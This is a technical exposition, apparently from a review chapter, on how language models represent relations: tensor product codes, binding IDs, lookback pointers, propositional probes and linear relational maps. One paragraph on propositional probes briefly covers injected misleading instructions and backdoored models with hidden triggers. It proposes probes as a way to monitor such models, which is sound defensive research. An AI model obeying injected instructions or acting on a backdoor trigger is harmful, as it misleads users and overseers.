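Conversely, if the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), placing any two matrices *A* and *B* side by side gives *W*. The two descriptions therefore cover the same codes for a fixed list of linearly independent roles. Transformers have no component that computes the tensor product of a word and its role as a separate step, but if each role has its own matrix in the weights, ordinary matrix multiplication is enough to produce the code.

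The formula covers a family of codes, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a linearly transformed TPR to a network's activations doesn't reveal which one the network uses. Their claim is about what these codes share, which is that each filler combines with its role by multiplication and the results are added together.

The formula is also close to the feature account, because the activation is a constant plus a sum of directions, one for each pair, such as *A* × cats for *cats as chaser*. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that TPRs include the linear representation hypothesis and add structure to it. They point out that replacing one filler with another always shifts the activation by the same amount. For example, changing the chaser from cats to wolves adds *A* × (wolves − cats), whatever animal is being chased. A list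 of unrelated role-specific features would also predict a constant shift. In a TPR, however, the shifts for all chasers come from a single matrix applied to the animals' ordinary vectors, so the direction for a new chaser should be predictable from its ordinary vector.

### From a relation to its roles

"*x* chases *y*" is a two-place predicate, but the role–filler code splits it into "cats is agent" and "dogs is patient", each about one animal. This works because the sentence describes a single event, so it is clear which event the animals take part in. The full statements would be "cats is the agent of this chase" and "dogs is the patient of this chase", which are again two-place because each links an animal to an event.

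With two events, the code runs into the same problem as a list of role-specific features. "Cats chase mice and wolves chase dogs" has the code

(cats + wolves) ⊗ agent + (mice + dogs) ⊗ patient

and "cats chase dogs and wolves chase mice" has exactly the same one. Unbinding the agent gives *cats + wolves* in both cases. Smolensky notes the same problem for two-letter strings. If a network adds the code for *ab* to the code for *cd*, using first and second position as roles, the result equals the code for *ad* plus the code for *cb*.

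Giving each verb's roles their own vectors only partly solves the problem. Smolensky discusses a model by McClelland and Kawamoto that has roles such as *loves-agent* and *eat-instrument*, each built from a verb and a more general role. Such roles would separate "cats chase mice" from "wolves bite dogs", but not from "wolves chase dogs".

One full solution adds an event index, a vector that marks which event a pair belongs to:

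cats ⊗ agent ⊗ event₁ + mice ⊗ patient ⊗ event₁ + wolves ⊗ agent ⊗ event₂ + dogs ⊗ patient ⊗ event₂

Each term is now a three-dimensional table of numbers. Unbinding event₁ leaves an ordinary TPR for "cats chase mice", and unbinding the agent from that gives *cats*. We can also read the formula as nested binding, since grouping the terms for event₁ gives the whole code for "cats chase mice" bound to the role of first event. The network would need a rule for numbering the events. If it numbered them in the order the text mentions them, swapping the two clauses would change the code even though the facts stay the same.

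The alternative is to bind the participants directly to each other, with one term per event:

chase ⊗ cats ⊗ mice + chase ⊗ wolves ⊗ dogs

Here the second position always holds the chaser and the third holds the animal being chased. Unbinding *chase* and *mice* gives *cats*, which identifies who chased the mice. This code needs no indices, and the order of the clauses doesn't matter.

Smolensky argues that this third-order code is itself a nested role–filler code. Filling the second gap in the two-place predicate "*x* chases *y*" gives the one-place predicate "*x* chases mice". Similarly, *cats* can fill the role *chaser of mice*, which is itself a binding of *chase* and *mice*. His argument relies on roles that include the other participant, so it does not show that the general roles of agent and patient can replace a relation when there are several events.

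The two solutions suit different cases. The third-order code has a fixed number of places, so "cats sleep" and "cats give mice to dogs" need tables with different numbers of dimensions. If cats chase dogs in the park on Monday and in the garden on Tuesday, the code contains *chase* ⊗ *cats* ⊗ *dogs* twice, and nothing connects the park to Monday. With event indices, the location and the day are two more roles of each event.

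They also differ in size. If the vectors for relations and animals each have 100 numbers, the third-order code needs 100 × 100 × 100, or a million numbers. For three roles and five events, the indexed code can use three numbers in each role vector and five in each index, so it needs only 100 × 3 × 5, or 1,500. But this indexed code can separate only five events exactly, while the third-order code can hold any set of chases, as long as the word vectors are linearly independent.

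### Interference between roles

If a network has more roles than dimensions for them, the role vectors can't all be linearly independent, and exact unbinding is no longer possible for every structure. Smolensky's simpler method uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. The result is the right filler plus a share of every other filler. Relative to the right one, the filler of role *j* intrudes on role *i* with weight

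(*r*ⱼ · *r*ᵢ) / (*r*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ)

In the running example this weight is zero, because the agent and patient vectors are perpendicular. Roles with similar vectors interfere most. If the patient vector were (1, 0), the table for "cats chase dogs" would be [[1, 1], [1, 0]], and multiplying it by the agent vector (1, 1) would give (2, 1), which is two parts *cats* to one part *dogs*. Multiplying by the correct unbinding vector, (0, 1), would still give exactly *cats*.

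Smolensky also estimated the interference for random role vectors of length 1 in *N* dimensions. The average size of one intrusion is proportional to 1/√*N*, as with random feature directions. The number of pairs the vector can hold before the combined intrusions are as strong as the right filler therefore grows in proportion to √*N*. His formula gives about 13 pairs for 100 dimensions and about 126 for 10,000. These figures are conservative because the formula adds up the sizes of all the errors, although positive and negative errors partly cancel. They also apply only to the simpler method. Up to *N* random role vectors in *N* dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so proper unbinding vectors could recover all the fillers exactly from an uncompressed TPR.

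Beyond that point the code deteriorates gradually. A TPR can always add another pair, unlike a memory with four boxes, which has no place for a fifth item. Each extra pair adds noise to every filler that the network later reads by this method.

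## How language models link entities to attributes across tokens

Role-specific features and tensor products can both put a whole relation into one vector. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it could also spread a relation over several of them. Take "cats chase mice and wolves chase dogs", which a plain role–filler code confuses with "cats chase dogs and wolves chase mice". Suppose the vectors at "cats" and "mice" share one tag, and those at "wolves" and "dogs" share another. An attention head can then retrieve what the cats chase by attending to the other vector with the cats' tag, so no single vector has to contain the fact that cats chase mice. Alternatively, one token's vector could contain a pointer, which is information that directs an attention head to a particular other token.

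*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about several boxes whose contents change, and trained probes to test whether the vector at the final token encodes the state of all the boxes at once. The probes found no consistent encoding of this global state in Llama-3.1-70B. The information could still be there in a form the probes couldn't read, but the result fits a model that leaves the facts at separate tokens and looks up a box's contents when needed.

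### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested whether language models link entities to attributes through shared tags, which they call binding IDs. In a typical example, the text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. This requires both a contextual relation, the link between Bob and Thailand, which only the text provides, and a stored relation, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. Most of the experiments used the language model LLaMA-30B.

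They hypothesize that the model gives each pair an ID and writes it into the vectors at both the name and the country. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose ID matches Bob's.

The first test was a form of activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a second text with different names and countries, and copied the vector at the first country in that text over the vector at "France" in the original. They kept the other vectors in the original text fixed, so the new vector could affect only the answer. If the copied vector contains a country and the ID of the first pair, the model should now answer that Alice lives in the capital of the new country and that Bob still lives in Bangkok. The model's answers matched this prediction. When the researchers replaced the vectors at both "Alice" and "France", the model gave the right city for the new name,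 but its predictions for Alice became roughly uniform.

The model does not seem to pair Alice with France just because the two words are close together. The models in this study add position information inside the attention heads, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other in this way until they had swapped places, which made almost no difference to the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, whoever the question was about.

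The researchers then asked whether the model simply adds the ID to the rest of the vector:

vector at the *k*-th name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

vector at the *k*-th country = *g*(country) + *c*(*k*)

Each ID thus consists of two vectors, *b*(*k*) for the name and *c*(*k*) for the country. Addition is enough here, although it failed in the word-sum code, because each vector contains only one name or country and one ID. If the model added up both names at a single token, the pairing would disappear:

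*f*(Alice) + *b*(1) + *f*(Bob) + *b*(2) = *f*(Alice) + *b*(2) + *f*(Bob) + *b*(1)

*c*(1) and *c*(2) can't be observed directly, but if the formula is right, subtracting the average vector for first countries from the average vector for second countries cancels what the countries themselves contribute and leaves *c*(2) − *c*(1). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". This should swap the two countries' IDs and change nothing else. They did the same for the names. The table gives the model's accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it agrees with the original text.

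| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

An accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city, because a model that had only lost the pairing would guess and score about 50%. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not just its size.

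The altered pairing also affected multi-step reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the question listed which colour the resident of each city likes and asked for Alice's favourite. The model had to link Alice to France, France to Paris, and Paris to a colour. Swapping one set of IDs reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored it to 71–77%.

### The geometry and scope of the IDs

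The IDs appear to occupy a continuous region of activation space rather than form a fixed set, and the distance between two IDs appears to determine whether the model can tell them apart. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt first removed the difference between the IDs of two pairs, which left the model guessing. They then added new IDs, made by mixing the ID differences they had measured in texts with three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new IDs were close together, but the model again matched names with countries reliably when they were far apart, even if the mixture used negative weights.

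The same IDs work in different kinds of text. The researchers replaced the IDs in a capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%. Replacement IDs from the capitals task gave an accuracy of 88%, compared with 80% for IDs from texts about people's favourite foods, 71% for IDs from texts about coloured shapes, and 31% for random vectors. IDs also transferred from sentences that list both names first and then both countries, joined by "respectively", with an accuracy of 87%, so syntax alone can't explain the pairing. The interventions worked in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked better in larger models.

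In one extension, each sentence linked a name, a country and a hobby, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". Swapping IDs again reduced accuracy to 3% or less. But the two sentences in each text shared one of the three terms, such as the country, so the model only had to track which of the other two terms went together.

A shared ID shows which items belong together, but not their roles. The capitals task doesn't require this information, because only the person can live in the country's capital. In "the captain helped the baker and the pilot helped the cook", matching IDs would connect the captain with the baker without determining who helped whom. The ID works like the event index in a role–filler code, and the model still needs to represent the roles. The separate vectors *b* and *c* might help represent them, but Feng and Steinhardt's tasks don't test this.

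They also found a task in which the model doesn't use binding IDs. They gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a list of answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied in vectors from a run on the same list with the letters swapped. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option, where the text is the same in both lists, almost completely reversed which letter the model chose. If the model used binding IDs, those vectors would contain only the label and its ID, which are the same in both lists, so copying them would have no effect. Each vector must therefore have contained the letter too, so in this task a single vector represented both the letter and its label.

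### Tags as the order of mention

In GPT-type models, the vector at "Alice" can't depend on later words, so the model has to give Alice an ID before it reads "France". An obvious candidate is a count of the items so far. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the ID is largely such a count, which they call an ordering ID.

Researchers used texts that put seven objects into seven boxes. One text begins with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the second mention of the box and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the first component followed the order in which the boxes had appeared. They found similar patterns in Llama3-8B and in models from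 the Qwen1.5 and Pythia families.

Next, they moved the vector for Box Z along this component in equal steps. After one step, the model completed the sentence with "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps with "map". The third step should have given "coat", but the model repeated "map". Steps four to six gave "string", "watch" and "meat", the last three objects in the text. Dai and colleagues suggest that such repetitions occur because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. The pattern held on average across six sets of 1,000 texts, with a different relation in each set. For example, the fourth object became the most common answer after three steps.

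To test whether the component measured how many tokens come before the box, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths at the start of the text. This changed the token count but not the order of the boxes. The component's value remained strongly correlated with the order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

Another control removed the relation by mentioning the same items in the same order without putting anything in a box, for example by stating that a bell and Box F "are scattered around". When a text did put objects in boxes, the component's value for an object correlated strongly with its value for the matching box, and the correlation was only slightly weaker without the relation. Dai and colleagues conclude that the component mainly encodes order, and that the model uses this order to match a box to its contents. An ordering ID would be there whether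 or not the text relates the items, unlike Feng and Steinhardt's tags, which mark items as belonging together.

Feng and Steinhardt's position test doesn't contradict this. They changed a vector's apparent position after the model had computed the vector, so if it already encoded "second name", the change would not have removed that information. In a text with one country per name, the second name goes with the second country, so an ordering ID and a binding ID predict the same answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only vectors in the question, so their experiments don't explain how the model encodes order in the vectors of the original text.

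### Pointers and lookbacks

If neighbouring items have similar tags, models should confuse neighbours in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined this in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using texts with up to 20 groups of items.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues set out to test an account based on earlier studies, including Prakash and colleagues' 2024 study of how models keep track of objects in boxes and their 2025 paper on lookbacks, which dealt with beliefs. In a lookback, an earlier token's vector contains some content and an address, and a later token's vector contains a matching pointer. An attention head compares the pointer with the address and copies the content to the later token. In the account being tested, the pointer is a position. For example, when asked what the second person loves, the model identifies the second group and retrieves the item stored there.

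The evidence for this was strongest in short texts. The study of beliefs used only two or three groups and always asked about the last item in a group. In texts with seven groups, both Prakash and colleagues and Dai and colleagues also found signs of a positional pointer, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. According to jackransome's blog post *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, Prakash and colleagues swapped either whole vectors or parts with up to 20 dimensions. Such swaps can show that a model uses an ordering ID, but not what form the ID takes inside the swapped part.

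Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts for which different pointers would lead to different answers:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second text and inserted it into the run on the original text, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. If the vector contains a position, it points to the second group, and the model should answer "jam". If it contains the name from the question, Ann, the model should find Ann in the original text and answer "ale". They call this a lexical mechanism. If the vector contains a pointer directly to the answer, "pie", the model should answer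 "pie". They call this mechanism reflexive because the pointer comes from the same word it leads back to.

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that all three mechanisms contributed to the answers. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Many of the remaining errors fell on nearby groups, as we would expect if neighbouring positions have similar tags.

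The balance between the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depends on word order. At "tea" in "Tim loves tea", the model has already read "Tim", so it can store Tim's identity in the vector at "tea". A question about what Tim loves can then use the lexical mechanism. The model can't store "tea" in the vector at "Tim", because at that point it hasn't read "tea", so a question about who loves tea needs another method. The models used the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in its group, and mainly the lexical one when it was the last.

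In this design, a reflexive pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from a vector that already contains the answer "pie". The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" after they inserted the vector, which is what we would expect if the vector were a pointer with nothing to point to. When they instead inserted the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

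They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score that the model gives to group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ × (height at *i* of a bell curve centred on group *P*) + *w*₂ × [*i* = *L*] + *w*₃ × [*i* = *R*]

*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The bell curve represents uncertainty about position and is wider in the middle of the list. The weights *w*₂ and *w*₃ also depend on the group's position in the list.

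The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's average predictions for all 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R*, using part of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95 on average. A model that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from assigning every group the same probability. Removing the positional term from the formula reduced its score to about 0.67, so position still matters a lot. The researchers report similar results for Qwen2.5-7B and for other tasks.

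When the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise. The positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

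Because of the lexical mechanism, a contextual relation isn't always spread across tokens. If the vector at "tea" contains Tim's identity, that vector alone represents much of the fact that Tim loves tea. A defender of the feature account could call this a role-specific feature, such as *loved by Tim*.

### How training produces such tags

Tags that mean different things in different texts resemble the variables of algebra. In 2025, Yang and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in pretrained language models, using a task where the model has to continue an abstract pattern. After "lake pen lake, cup tree", the right continuation is "cup" (the pattern ABA), and after "lake pen pen, cup tree" it is "tree" (ABB). According to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), Yang and colleagues identified three types of attention head. Symbol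 abstraction heads convert words into markers for A and B, so that A stands for "lake" in the first half and "cup" in the second. Symbolic induction heads reason over these markers, and retrieval heads convert them back into words.

Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch on this task to find out what causes such markers to form. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, which attended from the third word of the example to the earlier word that matched it. The networks rotated the vector at the last token in a way that depended on the pattern, instead of developing the other two types of head. The experiment therefore reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found.

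To measure whether a network used abstract markers, Li and Webb took the average difference between its vectors for ABA and ABB examples at the third word. They added this difference to the vector for an ABA example, or subtracted it from the vector for an ABB example, and recorded how often the network switched to the answer for the other pattern. The result depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

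| Training data | How often the answer switched |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| Every word can be A or B | 98% |
| Every word is always A or always B | near 0% |

With 200 examples, the networks failed to generalise at all. But the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words did solve new examples, as did those in which each word was always A or always B, so they must have found a solution that didn't rely on the markers. When Li and Webb continued training the networks with small vocabularies, the switching rate eventually rose sharply.

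The type of network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several transformer features that seem useful for handling symbols, and the modified networks still switched in 90–100% of cases. A plain MLP without attention switched in 100% of cases.

Li and Webb found the same pattern in a task closer to Feng and Steinhardt's. The network received a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to output "tall". Swapping binding IDs changed the answers in 100% of cases when any word could be a name or an attribute, but in 44% when each word always had the same function. With a vocabulary of five words, the figure was 23%. An MLP again reached 100%.

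The MLP results suggest that a network can use binding IDs without keeping a separate vector for each token. Li and Webb's MLP receives the whole sequence as one long vector, with a block of numbers for each position. This resembles the simplest role–filler codes, in which each role has its own numbers, although later layers can mix the blocks. Li and Webb don't yet know how the MLP implements the mechanism. Their test for abstract patterns is also compatible with a feature account, because the difference between ABA and ABB could be a single feature, "the example follows ABB".

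### Reading statements from activations

If a model tags the items that belong together, a researcher should be able to recover whole statements by decoding the items and comparing their tags. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed a method for doing this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*.

Earlier probes treated each statement as a unit. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used a language model to encode sentences about the properties of objects and the relations between them. Its probe used these encodings to determine which statements were true in a given text. With 100 names and 100 countries, a method that considers each statement separately has to check 10,000 possible statements about who lives where. A propositional probe decodes names and countries separately, so it needs only 200 directions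 and a way to pair names with countries.

The probe first identifies the items. For each kind of item, such as names or countries, the researchers average the activations for each value and subtract the average over all values. This gives one direction for Italy, another for Peru, and so on. At every token, the probe selects the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or no country if every dot product is below a threshold. The researchers applied these probes to layer 20 of Tulu-2-13B, which has 40 layers.

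To compare the tags, the researchers look for the binding subspace, the part of activation space in which items that belong together have similar vectors. Feng and Steinhardt had estimated ID vectors from averages, while the new method searches for the subspace using second derivatives (the Hessian). The resulting measure gives two activations a high score if their items belong together. For each country, the probe selects the name with the highest score. If a text mentions Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, and Italy's activation matches Greg's better than Laura's, the probe outputs "Greg lives in Italy".

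Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. The researchers built the probes using simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They scored the output with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements in both the probe's list and the true list divided by the number in either. If a text contains six facts and the probe returns five of them plus one false statement, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of what the researchers got by prompting the model.

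They then studied three situations in which a model's answers depart from the text. In the first, the prompt contained an injected instruction that misleads the model. In the second, the model had a backdoor, a hidden tendency from training to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. In the third, gender stereotypes influenced the answers. In all three, the probe's statements agreed with the text more closely than the model's answers did. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often encode the facts of a text faithfully but fail to use them in their answers, and propose using such probes to monitor models.

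These results show that the pairing was still readable when the model answered wrongly, but not that the model "believed" the decoded statement in any stronger sense, since the statements repeat what the text said. The method also allows only one relation for each kind of attribute, so the probe outputs "lives in" whenever it finds a country. It would presumably produce the same output for a text about someone who had left Italy as for one about someone who lives there. A matching score alone also wouldn't determine who helped whom in "the captain helped the baker". Feng and colleagues name role–filler binding and changes of state as subjects for further work.

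### Whether a binding ID is a feature

A binding ID can reasonably be counted as a feature because it corresponds to a direction or a small subspace, the model adds it to the rest of the activation, and changing it has predictable effects. Belonging to the second pair is also a one-place property of a token. If Dai and colleagues are right, the ID has a fixed meaning, such as "the second item of its kind", which a researcher could use to label an SAE entry.

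But this label doesn't determine what the text says about Bob. His ID is the same whether he lives in Thailand or France, as long as he comes second. It links him to a country by matching the country's ID, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat by matching the number on its hanger. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs of both the names and the countries, the answers stayed the same. New mixtures of IDs also worked, provided that the model could tell them apart. By contrast, swapping ordinary features, such as those for "France" and "Thailand", throughout the activations would change the answers.

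The information about who lives where therefore depends on whether two IDs match, which is a two-place relation between tokens. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that an attention head could make this comparison. In the formula for attention as a sum over pairs of features, the weights *M* would have to be large for IDs that match and small for those that don't.

Even with these tags, a single list of features for the whole text would not show which person lives in which country. A text in which Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand would give the same list as one in which Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France: *Alice*, *Bob*, *France*, *Thailand*, two tags for "first" and two for "second". An SAE might also split a continuous range of IDs among several entries, as it does with curved features, which would make the tags harder to recognise.

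## Stored relations as maps between entity vectors

The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" doesn't pair Davis with an instrument, so binding IDs and pointers can't explain how a model completes it. The stored relation *plays the instrument* might instead be an operation that turns a musician's vector into an instrument's. The simplest such operation adds the same vector for every musician, and a more flexible one multiplies the musician's vector by a matrix.

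### Word analogies and fixed offsets

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published the word-embedding arithmetic king − man + woman ≈ queen in 2013. If it works for every such pair, a single offset, woman − man, represents the relation between a male term and its female counterpart. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, recount that similar arithmetic linked countries to their capitals, and that researchers debated why it worked for only some relations. Grammatical relations may also appear as differences between word vectors, and a role–filler code would also produce parallel offsets.

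The usual test makes the method look better than it is. As Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 and Anna Rogers and colleagues in 2017, it leaves the three input words out of the candidate answers. Some made-up vectors show why this matters:

man = (1, 1)  woman = (1, 2)  king = (6, 1)  queen = (6, 4)

Here king − man + woman is (6, 2), which is one unit from king and two from queen, so the nearest word is king. The test excludes king, which leaves queen as the nearest word, and the answer counts as correct even though the offset covers only a third of the distance from king to queen. Queen is also the nearest neighbour of king, so the test would give the same answer without "man" and "woman". Linzen proposed simple baselines to detect such cases.

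A fixed offset also has a mathematical limit. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, so an offset *b* for *plays the instrument* would have to satisfy

Davis + *b* = trumpet  Armstrong + *b* = trumpet

Subtracting one equation from the other gives Davis = Armstrong. In practice each sum only has to be closer to "trumpet" than to any other word, so the two vectors can differ a little. But Hernandez and colleagues' dataset lists 513 musicians and only six instruments, so a fixed offset would force the musicians' vectors into six tight clusters, with little room to encode nationality or the century they lived in. Symmetric relations cause a different problem, because if hot + *b* = cold and cold + *b* = hot, then *b* must be zero.

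A matrix can handle both cases. Suppose Davis is (1, 3) and Armstrong is (1, −2), where the first number represents the instrument. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]] sets the second number to zero, so it sends both men to (1, 0) while their own vectors stay different. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, −1]] swaps hot = (2, 1) with cold = (2, −1). A matrix still gives only one result per subject, so it doesn't suit a relation like *parent of* when someone has several children.

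### Linear relational embeddings

A linear relational embedding (LRE) uses one matrix *W*ᵣ and one constant vector *b*ᵣ for each relation *r*:

*o* ≈ *W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ

Here *s* is the subject's vector and *o* is the object's. According to Hernandez and colleagues, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton's 2001 version used only the matrix, and later researchers added the constant. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Hinton's 1986 work.

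Those early networks were designed to use such maps. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether language models, which learn only to predict text, behave as if they use them too. In their experiments, *s* is the vector at the last token of the subject in an early or middle layer, and *o* is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next word. The actual function *F* from *s* to *o* passes through many layers of attention and MLPs, so it is far from linear.

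The researchers approximated *F* with its Jacobian *J*, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in *o* changes with each number in *s*. Close to a particular subject *s*₀,

*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Js* + (*F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀)

The Jacobian gives *W*ᵣ, and the last bracket gives *b*ᵣ. The researchers averaged both over eight subjects, using a prompt for each that listed the other seven as examples. This involves no training, so the map can't have learned the task on its own, as a probe might. The averaged matrix underestimated how strongly *o* responds to *s*, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for their main model, GPT-J.

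They evaluated the maps on new subjects for which the model already gave the right answer. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same first token as the model. Causality is how often the map can be used to change the answer. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, the researchers calculated

new *s* = *s* + *W*ᵣ⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

where *o* is the output vector for Miles Davis and *o*′ the output vector for Cat Stevens. They inserted the new vector into the model and counted a success if "guitar" became the top prediction. In place of the exact inverse they used an approximation that keeps only the strongest components of *W*ᵣ, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise.

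| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% |
| Musician to instrument | 59% | 76% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. A fixed offset was less faithful for every type of relation, so the matrix is needed. The maps also did much worse when applied to the subject's starting embedding, which suggests the early layers first add facts about the subject to its vector.

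The linear methods fail on facts the model knows. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but none of the methods reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose objects are people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

Where a map works, it can recover a fact from the subject's vector even when the model doesn't output that fact. The researchers wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model gave the true answer in 2% of cases, while applying the map to the subject's vector (the one at "England" in this example) gave it in 54%.

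### Why some relations have a linear map

Merullo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training texts of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and measured causality for 24 factual relations. In the OLMo models, whose checkpoints they could test throughout training, average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59).

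Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Whether a model reached this number early or late in training made little difference. Below the threshold, a model could give correct answers without having a good map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 0.44. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The researchers didn't alter the training data, so the cause could be something else that correlates with frequency.

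In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness instead of causality in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found a weaker link with co-occurrence (0.46). They propose that a relation has a faithful map when the answer is among the things the model readily associates with the subject.

To test this, they built a map that contains no information about the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the Jacobians over other subjects of the same type. They then checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what a country's capital is. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74. Controlling for how common the answer words were, or for how many subjects shared an answer, didn't weaken the correlation.

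The strength of the correlation depends on the model and the prompt. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a line break at the start. In Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, reading the subject's vector directly with the model's output layer predicted faithfulness better.

Some relations didn't fit the pattern. Maps for a name's gender were more faithful than predicted because, with only two possible answers, a map can often be right even if the name mainly evokes something other than gender. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer, were less faithful than predicted.

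Faithfulness scores can also be misleading because they compare only the first token of each answer. The model's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so a map could match it without identifying any particular university. For the relations covering presidents' birth years and election years, faithfulness was initially 100%, but both the map and the model were predicting only the space before the number. After the researchers corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

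Subjects can be ambiguous too. For the actor Barry Sobel, the relation-free map produced words such as "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc" it produced "machining", because CNC is also a term in manufacturing. Such errors may partly explain why the map was a poor guide to individual facts. Within a relation, how highly the map ranked the model's answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.24 with how highly the LRE ranked them.

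### Relations or properties of the subject

The words "plays the" come after "Miles Davis", so they cannot affect the vector there. The examples earlier in the prompt could still reveal the relation, but Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject. The vector must therefore contain the information that Davis played the trumpet even when nothing before it indicates the relation.

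This makes it possible to rewrite the map as a set of monadic features. Let *d* be the direction that the model's output layer uses to score the word "trumpet". Apart from a normalisation step, the score that the map gives to "trumpet" is

*d* · (*W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ) = (*W*ᵣᵀ*d*) · *s* + *d* · *b*ᵣ

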